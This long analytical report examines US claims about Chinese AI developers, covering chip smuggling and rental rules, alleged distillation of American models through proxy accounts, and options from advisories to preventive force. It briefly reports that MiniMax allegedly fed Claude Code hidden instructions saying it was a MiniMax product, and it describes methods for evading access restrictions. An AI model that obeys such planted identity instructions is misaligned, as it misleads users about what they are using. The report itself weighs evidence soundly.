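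A Chinese company can also rent chips located outside China over the internet. This was apparently legal for years. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, had advised that supplying computing capacity was not an export, because the supplier shipped nothing to the user. In October 2023 BIS banned exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but it did not say whether the ban covered renting chips remotely.

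A BIS rule restricting chip rental took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of computing power. That is roughly the power of 750 H100s, or 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Some data centres that already rent to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

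BIS now says this kind of renting has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the bureau's earlier advice. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), adds that BIS had urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. So an official who says that a Chinese company "accessed" American chips may be describing smuggling, or a rental that the government's own guidance had allowed.

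### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Suppose a company wants its model to write better software. It sends 100,000 programming problems to the stronger model, collects the solutions, throws away those that fail a test, and trains its own model on the rest. It can also ask the stronger model to grade the weaker one's attempts. The company gets examples of the stronger model's behavior, but not the model itself. The most useful examples include the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer.

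Distillation aims to produce a more compact model that mimics a larger one, according to an IBM explanation cited by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Developers often use it to make cheap versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that distil someone else's model without permission, by using false accounts or breaking the terms they agreed to.

Distillation cannot fully replace chips. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge amount of text, which takes most of the computing power, and then refine it for particular tasks in post-training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), said that measures against distillation mainly affect post-training and the smaller releases between flagships. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's new name for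 AI.) He thought limits on rented computing power would matter more for the flagships.

### DeepSeek's chips, June 2025

A senior State Department official made the first detailed claim anonymously, in a Reuters interview that NDTV carried under the title *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. The official said DeepSeek "has willingly provided and will likely continue to provide support" to Chinese military and intelligence work. The official also said the company was passing users' information to China's surveillance apparatus and had "large volumes" of Nvidia H100 chips.

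The official was more careful about how DeepSeek got the chips, saying that it "sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export controls". The official would not say whether the company had succeeded, or give details of the shell companies, but the headline said that DeepSeek had "evaded" the controls.

In the same sentence, the official said that DeepSeek was trying to use American chips remotely in Southeast Asian data centres. Reuters noted that Chinese companies were allowed to do this unless they were on a trade blacklist or the exporter knew they were using the chips to help develop weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek was not on a blacklist. The official's sentence described an attempt with an unknown result and an apparently lawful plan, but a reader could easily have thought it described two violations.

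The only evidence the official mentioned was that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the Chinese army and defence industry. Reuters could not verify the records. Some entries might have concerned DeepSeek's models that anyone can download for free, but the official said the company's support went beyond that. Releasing a few of the records would have let outsiders check the official's claim, probably at less risk than releasing intercepted communications.

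Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese ministries answered Reuters' questions. Nvidia said its review indicated that DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". Three other people told Reuters that DeepSeek did have H100s bought after the ban, though far fewer than the 50,000 a rival's chief executive had claimed.

Nvidia had an interest in denying that its chips had been smuggled, since it wanted permission to sell more of them in China. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, unintentionally gave its denial some support. He complained in a letter that Nvidia's technical help had enabled DeepSeek to get more out of its H800s, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). DeepSeek could still have owned smuggled chips as well as H800s.

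### Blackwells in Inner Mongolia, February 2026

On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official made this claim without qualification, but said that the chips were "likely" at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia and that the model had "likely" relied on distillation too.

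The official named a chip, a company and a region, but would not say how DeepSeek had obtained the Blackwells or how the government knew. The Information, an American technology news site, had reported in December that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells, citing unnamed sources. Reuters treated the official's remark as the government's confirmation, and it may well have been, but readers could not tell whether the official had separate intelligence or had relied on the same sources as The Information. If the sources were the same, the Reuters report would have added little.

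The official also said the government expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips. This is plausible, because a company with smuggled chips would want to hide them. But it also means that examining the finished model and finding no trace of Blackwells would not disprove the claim, because the official had predicted that result. CIA analysts reasoned in a similar way when they dismissed Iraq's explanation of its aluminium tubes as a cover story.

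Nvidia declined to comment in February. In December it had said such smuggling "seems far-fetched" but that it pursued any tip it received, according to ICT Business' *China Rejects Claims It Was Spying on Nvidia*. DeepSeek did not respond. The Chinese embassy in Washington criticised the "expansive use of export controls" but did not deny that the chips were in Inner Mongolia.

Nvidia's larger argument is that selling advanced chips to China discourages Chinese companies such as Huawei from working harder to catch up. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, made this argument, as did David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. Someone could accept this policy argument and still believe that DeepSeek had smuggled chips.

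### Megaspeed, November 2026

Officials have sometimes revealed their suspicions by disagreeing in public. The US government suspects Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia's chips, of redirecting some of them to China, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms’ remote access to AI chips*. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told CNBC that several departments had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Americans generally need a licence to supply certain goods to foreign companies on the list. Bessent said the decision belonged to the Commerce Department, and President Trump told reporters that there were "two different views", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

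Bessent spoke under his own name, so the public knew that several departments took the suspicion seriously, but it did not learn why. Whether the government blacklists a company is not a reliable guide to the strength of the evidence. It can blacklist a company without proving anything in court, and it can leave one off the list for diplomatic reasons, as *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports it did with DeepSeek.

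### The White House memo, April 2026

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum called *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*. He described "deliberate, industrial-scale" campaigns by foreign entities, particularly in China, to distill American models, using proxy accounts to avoid detection. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he added that copying could strip out safeguards meant to keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

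A State Department cable soon went further and named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, had accused the same three companies earlier in the year. The government may have been repeating what the two American companies told it, or it may have identified the same three through its own intelligence.

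A critique from Fudan University in Shanghai argued that Washington had turned a technical dispute into a coordinated policy campaign because it was uneasy about China's progress, especially in open-source models. This argument concerns the government's motives and does not settle whether the copying took place.

### The September advisory

The most detailed public claim is in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign communications, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect American networks. On 8 September, the three agencies accused six Chinese companies of having "extracted billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from American models since at least late 2024. A token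 is a word or part of a word. The table includes details about Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, from Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

| Company | Period | American models | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Coding and mathematics in its Kimi models |
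| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT | Coding, customer service and image creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning and coding in its M2 model |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT | Coding and agentic functions in its Step 4 model |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT, Claude | Chain-of-thought reasoning |

American AI companies restrict use of their models from China. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies got around this by sending requests through "transfer stations", grey-market services that hide where a request comes from. They said the companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers, and used software that switched to another route if one was blocked. MiniMax allegedly gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, hidden instructions saying it was a MiniMax product.

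The agencies used the word "likely" in their accusations only when discussing the Chinese government, writing that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". If they used the word as American intelligence analysts do, they meant a 55 to 80 per cent chance, but they gave no confidence level. They did not say that Beijing had ordered the copying. Speaking in Dallas that same day, Bessent did not distinguish the six companies from the country: "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us."

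The agencies stated the rest as fact. They described the methods at length but published no request logs or account records to support the accusations against each company. Such records would not be enough to prove some of the claims, because an American company can see who is sending requests and what its model answers, but not what the customer does with the answers. For example, the agencies wrote that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. They may have learned this from a source inside Moonshot, or inferred it because the models gave similar answers. An inside source would usually be much stronger evidence, but the agencies did not say which they had.

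The agencies also called distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, and said the scale and sophistication of the campaigns showed this. The scale suggests that the companies found copying valuable, but it doesn't show how much of a model's ability came from it. DeepSeek wrote in its technical report that it pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, thousands of times more than a few billion. Well-chosen answers can improve a model far more than their number suggests, so this comparison doesn't refute the agencies, but their stated reasons don't support a word as strong as "core".

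Some of the details look wrong. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September. DeepSeek had already published R1 in January. It kept updating V3 during 2025, so the agencies may have meant a later version, but then their end date would be wrong. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which Moonshot could have used without a false account because OpenAI had made it available for anyone to download and build on.

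These mistakes do not make the main accusation false, and some may just be careless drafting. Readers could find them because the agencies named particular models and dates. The anonymous remarks about DeepSeek's chips were too vague for anyone to catch a similar error.

### Where the evidence came from

The agencies did not say whose records they based the accusations on. Much of the material most likely came from American AI companies, which run the services and can see suspicious traffic. Help Net Security lists several signs of such traffic, such as accounts that run around the clock without human pauses, or new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately. The NSA may have added intercepted communications.

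The companies had already been making similar accusations. In early 2025 OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and DeepSeek was among the companies it investigated, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. In February 2026 OpenAI sent the House committee on China a memo that Yusuf Mahmood cited in written testimony on distillation attacks. In September Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

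The agencies listed several versions of Google's Gemini model among the targets, so they may have had data from Google, but they did not say so.

All these companies would benefit commercially if customers saw cheap Chinese models as copies, or if Washington restricted the companies that make them. Those models compete with theirs, and AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 has been gaining ground in the United States. The American companies also hold the best records of what happened. Their commercial interest is a good reason to have someone independent examine those records, but the government's advisory does not show whether the agencies did this or simply accepted the companies' conclusions.

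The most useful support came from people who know the Chinese companies. They told Reuters in November 2026 that American defences against distillation had slowed development at Moonshot and Z.AI (Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). One said the defences had helped to delay Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. Another said Moonshot had turned to models from Google and Meta because training data from Anthropic and OpenAI had become harder to get. Google and Meta did not immediately respond.

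These people were anonymous too, and Reuters may have spoken to only a few. But they were describing a practical problem, and blocked access would have delayed the companies only if they had been relying on it. They also suggested that chips still mattered a great deal. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. The Information reported that Moonshot had already dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

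### How China and the companies replied

China's Commerce Ministry responded to the advisory the next day. It called the claims groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese AI companies. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance.

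The Commerce Ministry's denial may have meant that the six companies had not copied American models, or that they had done nothing wrong by copying them. The agencies had already accepted that distillation can be legitimate, and they objected to false accounts and broken terms of use.

The ministry had a better case when it accused Washington of double standards. The agencies listed xAI's Grok among the victims of Chinese distillation, but Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had itself used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget. His admission does not excuse anyone else who does the same.

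DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to AP. In July, Moonshot had told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3 had improved because of original changes to its architecture, and denied that distillation explained the gains. That denial does not rule out training on Claude's answers, because Moonshot could have done so and still owed most of the improvement to its own engineers.

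### What prosecutors have charged

Officials can make a claim in an interview or an advisory without showing the accused the evidence. In a criminal case, prosecutors must show the defence the evidence they rely on and prove the charge beyond reasonable doubt. They usually need invoices, shipping papers and messages, which outsiders can examine more easily than an intelligence intercept.

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case that local media linked to shipments of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. *DeepSeek accused of using smuggled Nvidia chips* reports that American prosecutors have accused another group of sending banned chips to China through Malaysia, using a sham real estate company as cover. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company had pleaded guilty over exports and attempted exports of H100 and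 H200 chips worth at least $160 million.

Hsu's guilty plea is firmer evidence of smuggling than anything the two anonymous officials told Reuters. It shows that people do smuggle such chips, which makes the claims about DeepSeek more plausible. But it does not by itself show which AI company used the chips, or whether that company knew how they had reached China, so it doesn't confirm that DeepSeek had Blackwells in Inner Mongolia.

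Distillation may be harder to prosecute. The agencies accused the Chinese companies of violating terms of use, which companies normally enforce by closing accounts or suing. The Justice Department does prosecute more direct theft of AI secrets. In 2024 it indicted a former Google engineer on charges of taking trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, but that case concerned confidential files, not the answers a model gives to customers.

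## How far can outsiders check claims about a rival's AI?

Outsiders can check some claims about Chinese AI fairly well and others hardly at all. Chip smuggling leaves evidence in customs entries, advertisements and court files, and anyone can test a model once its developer has released it. But outsiders can't tell from a finished model which chips its developer used, and they can't test a model that a company hasn't released.

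| Claim | What would confirm it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Smugglers took chips to China | Invoices, shipping papers, or serial numbers of chips found there | The missing chips turn up in data centres elsewhere |
| A company trained a given model on smuggled chips | Purchase records and logs of the training run | An independent inspection of the company's computers and logs |
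| A company distilled an American model | Account logs tied to the company, and its training data | Training data that came from somewhere else |
| A rival is near a dangerous capability | Strong results in tests of its best model, released or not | Weak results in the same tests |

### Counting smuggled chips

Customs records cover the most trade. The exporting country normally records goods leaving and the importing country records them arriving, so a large mismatch suggests that somebody misdescribed them. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI computing, reports that China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Epoch AI calls the gap "consistent with" smuggling. The figures don't support a much stronger claim, because customs offices can also classify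 the same goods differently.

A rise in shipments is more ambiguous. In March 2025 Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia, more than four times as much as a year earlier. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Malaysia might be building its own data centres or passing the machines on to China.

Records that name the chips are better evidence, but there are few of them. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth $13.4 million, less than 0.5% of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips. Its count is almost certainly too low, since smugglers have little reason to name a banned chip on the paperwork.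 Some reportedly labelled their shipments as tea or toys.

That detail comes from CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which also used resale listings. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers who mentioned their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per listing for complete servers and 400 for separate cards. The total came to around 100,000 H100s. CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can easily exaggerate their stock, and two sellers can advertise the same chips.

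Court files give the firmest evidence about particular cases. On 19 March 2026 American authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, over an alleged scheme to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through intermediaries. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, the accused allegedly used false documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. If so, an inspector who reports that all the machines are in place can miss smuggling. Investigators may also obtain private messages, like those Gerut (2026) describes in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*.

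Licences for H200 sales to China became available under a new rule in January 2026, so even a photograph of a powerful Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre is not necessarily evidence of a crime. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit sales of up to a million chips.

### Why the estimates vary so much

Researchers turn these fragments into a total by starting with the known cases and estimating how many more went undetected. They run a simulation thousands of times, each time with different plausible values for whatever they don't know, and report the median and spread of the results. CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

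Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the newest full estimate, puts the total up to the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that counts a more powerful chip as several H100s. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Most of this uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of smuggling investigators have detected. If the known cases brought 200,000 H100-equivalents into China and make up 80 per cent of the trade, the total is 250,000, but if they make up only 10 per cent, it is 2 million. With little evidence available, Epoch AI based its central guess of 25 per cent partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the top of its range as 80 per cent in the main text but 60 per cent in a note.

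The known cases are uncertain too. Epoch AI adds up allegations covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents, roughly nine-tenths of which involve two companies, Super Micro and Megaspeed. In the Super Micro case, the indictment states that only $510 million worth of servers reached China, though other passages imply a good deal more. Megaspeed, the Singapore company that American officials disagreed about in public, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China or may have a lawful explanation, so Epoch AI's model allows for any number from none to all of them.

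Epoch AI made a second estimate from the Chinese side, multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. Averaging this estimate with the one based on known cases produced a narrower range than either had alone. The narrowing is only partly justified, because some cases appear in both estimates and averaging would not remove an error they shared. Epoch AI's figure for 2024, 169,000 chips, is close to CNAS's, but this gives little reassurance because Epoch AI borrowed much of the dealer method from CNAS.

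But even the low end of the range is a very large number of chips. Good evidence supports the claim that smugglers have supplied China on a large scale, although nobody knows the total to within a factor of two.

### Which chips trained the model?

To show that a company trained a particular model on smuggled chips, an accuser has to prove that the company had the chips and used them for that model. The model itself provides little evidence. It consists of numbers, called parameters or weights, that the developer adjusts during training, and training on different chips can produce much the same numbers.

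A released model may offer small hints about the chips used to train it. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, says that Nvidia's Blackwell chips have built-in support for microscaling, a compact number format. If DeepSeek released a model in that format, it would fit the American official's claim about Blackwells in Inner Mongolia. But a developer can also convert a model to a new format after training it on other chips.

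Satellite photographs can show a data centre's size and cooling equipment, but not the make of chip inside. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate of the capacity of a Huawei data centre at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips. A large building that uses a lot of power in that region is therefore weak evidence of Blackwell chips.

Even proof that a Chinese company used Nvidia chips would not prove smuggling. In June 2025 Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Uren (2026) writes in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that DeepSeek reportedly tried to train its V4 model on Huawei chips, failed, and went back to Nvidia, and that Chinese companies have older Nvidia chips as well as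 smuggled ones.

The best evidence would be the logs of the training run and purchase records with serial numbers. DeepSeek could offer both to an independent inspector. That it hasn't done so proves little, because a company with nothing to hide might still refuse to give a foreign government access to its computers.

### Checking DeepSeek's arithmetic

Outsiders can quite thoroughly check DeepSeek's claim that training V3 cost $5.6 million, because the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the necessary figures. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek reports using 2.788 million H800 chip-hours and assumes a rent of $2 per chip-hour.

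By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Cost | 2.788 million hours × $2 | About $5.6 million |
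| Chip time | 2.788 million hours × 3,600 seconds | About 10 billion seconds |
| Speed of each chip | 3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 10 billion | About 330 trillion operations a second |

An H800 has a theoretical maximum of 989 trillion operations a second at ordinary precision and about 1,500 trillion at the lower precision DeepSeek used for much of the work. Chips never reach their top speed in training because they spend time waiting for data from each other. A rate of 330 trillion is feasible, since it is about a third of the first maximum and just over a fifth of the second. DeepSeek's engineers measured 385 to 432 trillion, depending on how they counted some operations that the rule of thumb leaves out. Epoch AI did a similar calculation in early 2025 and found no evidence that DeepSeek had understated its costs. It was more puzzled that the run had been so expensive.

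The check could have exposed an impossible claim. If DeepSeek had claimed only 300,000 chip-hours, each chip would have had to do about 3,000 trillion operations a second, twice what an H800 can manage. But DeepSeek supplied most of the inputs to the check. Outsiders can download V3 and count its parameters, but they have to trust DeepSeek that it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, a normal figure for a model of this size.

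The calculation cannot show where the chips came from, because a smuggled H800 works as fast as a legal one. It cannot even rule out H100s, since the two chips have the same top speed and differ in how fast they move data, as Denain and Wu (2026) note in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. DeepSeek's engineers describe at length how they redesigned the model to cope with the H800's slower connections. They would have had less reason to do this with H100s, so it is decent evidence that they used H800s for V3, but DeepSeek could have kept H100s for other work.

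Nvidia has supported part of DeepSeek's account, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. It confirmed that the 512 H800 chips used to train R1, the model DeepSeek built on V3, had arrived before the American restrictions took effect. Nvidia has sales records that outsiders lack, though it has a commercial interest in the answer.

### What the $5.6 million leaves out

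DeepSeek's report said that the $5.6 million figure for V3 excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people repeated the figure without that caveat. At the three companies Denain and Wu examined, OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.AI, final training runs took only 10 to 23 per cent of spending on computing for research and development. If V3 was similar, its full computing bill would have been between about $25 million and $58 million. SemiAnalysis, a firm of chip industry analysts, believes DeepSeek has spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, though DeepSeek used that hardware for many models. The $5.6 million is therefore credible as the cost of one training run, but not of catching up with American companies.

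In the September advisory, the three agencies objected that the figure left out the cost of data DeepSeek had acquired through malicious distillation, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026). The arithmetic above can't test this claim. Training on a token takes the same number of operations whoever wrote it, so DeepSeek could have reported its chip-hours honestly and still have copied some of its data.

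But the omitted cost would probably have been small. In early 2025 OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for output from o1, its best reasoning model at the time. At that price, five billion tokens would have cost $300,000, about a twentieth of the V3 figure. The objection is much stronger if "cost" means what DeepSeek would have had to spend to produce equally good examples itself, but the agencies didn't estimate that.

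### What account logs can prove

An American company's logs record who opened an account, how they paid, where their requests came from and what they asked. Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it had found more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and blamed three Chinese developers "with high confidence".

| Developer | Exchanges | How Anthropic says it identified the source |
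|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data, and timing that matched its published product plans |

The content and timing of requests can suggest their purpose. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to grade answers against set criteria and to write out the reasoning behind completed answers. An ordinary customer might occasionally do either, but thousands of near-identical requests look like an attempt to produce training examples. MiniMax's accounts switched nearly half their traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. This is strong evidence that somebody was collecting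 answers from the best model available.

The logs can therefore prove that people at a company collected millions of answers, but not what the company did with them. The counts may also be wrong. Anthropic says services that resell access to Claude mix distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests to make detection harder.

Epoch AI describes a late stage in the training of DeepSeek's R1 that used only about 800,000 examples. Even 150,000 exchanges, if they were good, could have made a real difference at that stage, but nobody has shown that DeepSeek used them there.

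Anthropic said it was publishing its account to make the evidence available, but it published a summary, not the logs. The logs contain customers' requests, so Anthropic could hardly post them online. It could let an independent examiner read them in confidence and report whether they support the accusation. OpenAI and Google could do the same with their own logs.

### Why similar answers prove less

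Without the logs, outsiders can only compare the models. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, found that Z.AI's GLM-5 often identified itself as Claude. Denain and Wu put little weight on this, because the web is now full of text that Claude and other models wrote. A model trained on ordinary web pages could learn to call itself Claude even if its developer had never used Claude. Two models may also give similar answers because their developers trained them on the same books and websites.

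A model's style of reasoning can be just as misleading. DeepSeek says in its technical report that it distilled reasoning from its own R1 models into V3. Someone who noticed that V3 reasoned like a stronger model would be right to suspect distillation, but could easily misidentify the model it was distilled from.

Deliberately planted markers would be better evidence. An American company could include a harmless peculiarity, such as an invented fact, in its answers to suspicious accounts and later check whether the Chinese model repeated it. If the peculiarity appeared nowhere else, a match would be very hard to explain innocently. The company would need to record the marker with an independent party beforehand, or sceptics could say it had found a coincidence and called it a marker.

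Open weights make this kind of testing easier. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, and people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times when Scientific American published *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Anyone with enough computing power can run the model privately, repeat another researcher's test on exactly the same version, and see the probability of each possible next word. If the developer has also released the version from before post-training, researchers can compare the two to see which habits appeared during post-training. But the weights don't include a list of the training data, and a company can avoid all of these tests by keeping its model closed.

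### Released and unreleased models

Nobody can test a claim that a rival is "near" a dangerous capability until its terms are defined. "Close to superintelligence" is too vague to test, unlike "able to break into a well-defended network without human help."

Testing a rival's model is straightforward if the rival has released it. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. CAISI is part of the American government, which has an interest in that conclusion, but researchers in any country can download DeepSeek's models and repeat the performance tests. These tests establish only a minimum for what a model can do, because somebody may later get more out of it with better instructions or tools.

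Outsiders can learn much less about what a company has not released. DeepSeek wrote that V4 trailed the best models by about three to six months, but its staff might already have been working on a better model when it published V4. Denain and Wu found that most research computing goes on work other than the final runs of released models, including experiments, artificial training data and models that outsiders never see. This does not mean companies are hiding powerful systems. Denain and Wu think the three companies they studied had probably either released their largest models or built their private ones on the same foundations.

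Outsiders can estimate how much computing power a rival has. Epoch AI calculates that about 10 per cent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72 per cent in the United States, and that the Horinger data centre has 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one. These figures make it unlikely that a Chinese company is secretly training a model far larger than any American one.

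They are less useful for ruling out a smaller but dangerous model. The total depends on the very uncertain number of smuggled chips, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Developers also keep finding ways to train better models with less computing. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much computing as V3 but did significantly worse in tests. And chips, like Iraq's aluminium tubes, have more than one use. A company may have bought them to answer customers' questions rather than to train a new model. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses its computing power unless suppliers have to identify their customers.

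To support a claim that a Chinese company had a dangerous unreleased model, an official would need a source inside the company or access to its internal test results, and the public would see neither. If the company denied having such a model, outsiders could not prove the denial true unless inspectors could test every model it had.

### Hidden weapons or massed troops?

Claims about a released model's capabilities are the most like claims about Russia's massed troops, because anyone with the right equipment can check them. Claims about large-scale chip smuggling come next. Researchers can see the effects of smuggling in several countries' records, but they can't count the chips as satellite companies counted tanks.

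Distillation is unusual because the accusers hold nearly all the observable evidence. Millions of requests passed through American companies' own computers, so an independent examiner could read the evidence without exposing a spy. But it is as hard to see what the Chinese companies did with the answers as it was to see Putin's intentions.

The claim that DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled Blackwells is closer to the claims about Iraq, because outsiders would struggle to check it. The chips are indoors, the finished model doesn't show which chips trained it, and officials have said that DeepSeek would remove signs that it used them. Inspectors would at least know what to look for. An unreleased model is easier to hide than a chemical weapon because a company can store it on a few disks that are easy to move, so failing to find one would be very weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

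## How could claims about a rival's AI justify escalation or restraint?

How much evidence a government needs about a rival's AI depends on what it plans to do. Warning companies about an imaginary threat wastes some of their effort, but bombing a data centre because of one may start a war. The US government has so far used its claims about Chinese AI to support warnings, prosecutions, blacklisting and tighter export controls. Kratsios, Bessent, the three agencies and the anonymous officials who spoke to Reuters did not call for force, and no American official seems to have publicly used such claims to argue for it.

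### Six responses, from advice to force

| Response | What a claim has to establish | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive advice to companies | Somebody is using the methods described | Taken, in the September advisory |
| Prosecution | A named person broke a particular law, beyond reasonable doubt | Taken, in several smuggling cases |
| Blacklisting | A named company poses a serious enough risk | Taken against Megaspeed and six linked companies, but not DeepSeek |
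| Wider export controls | Rivals gain something important through a gap in the rules, and closing it would slow them | Taken, in the November rule on rented chips, with more before Congress |
| Cyber sabotage | A particular project is dangerous and close to success, and the attack would stop it without spreading | Only proposed, as far as the public knows |
| Preventive force | Everything sabotage requires, and also that nothing milder would work and that war is the smaller danger | Only discussed, by people outside government |

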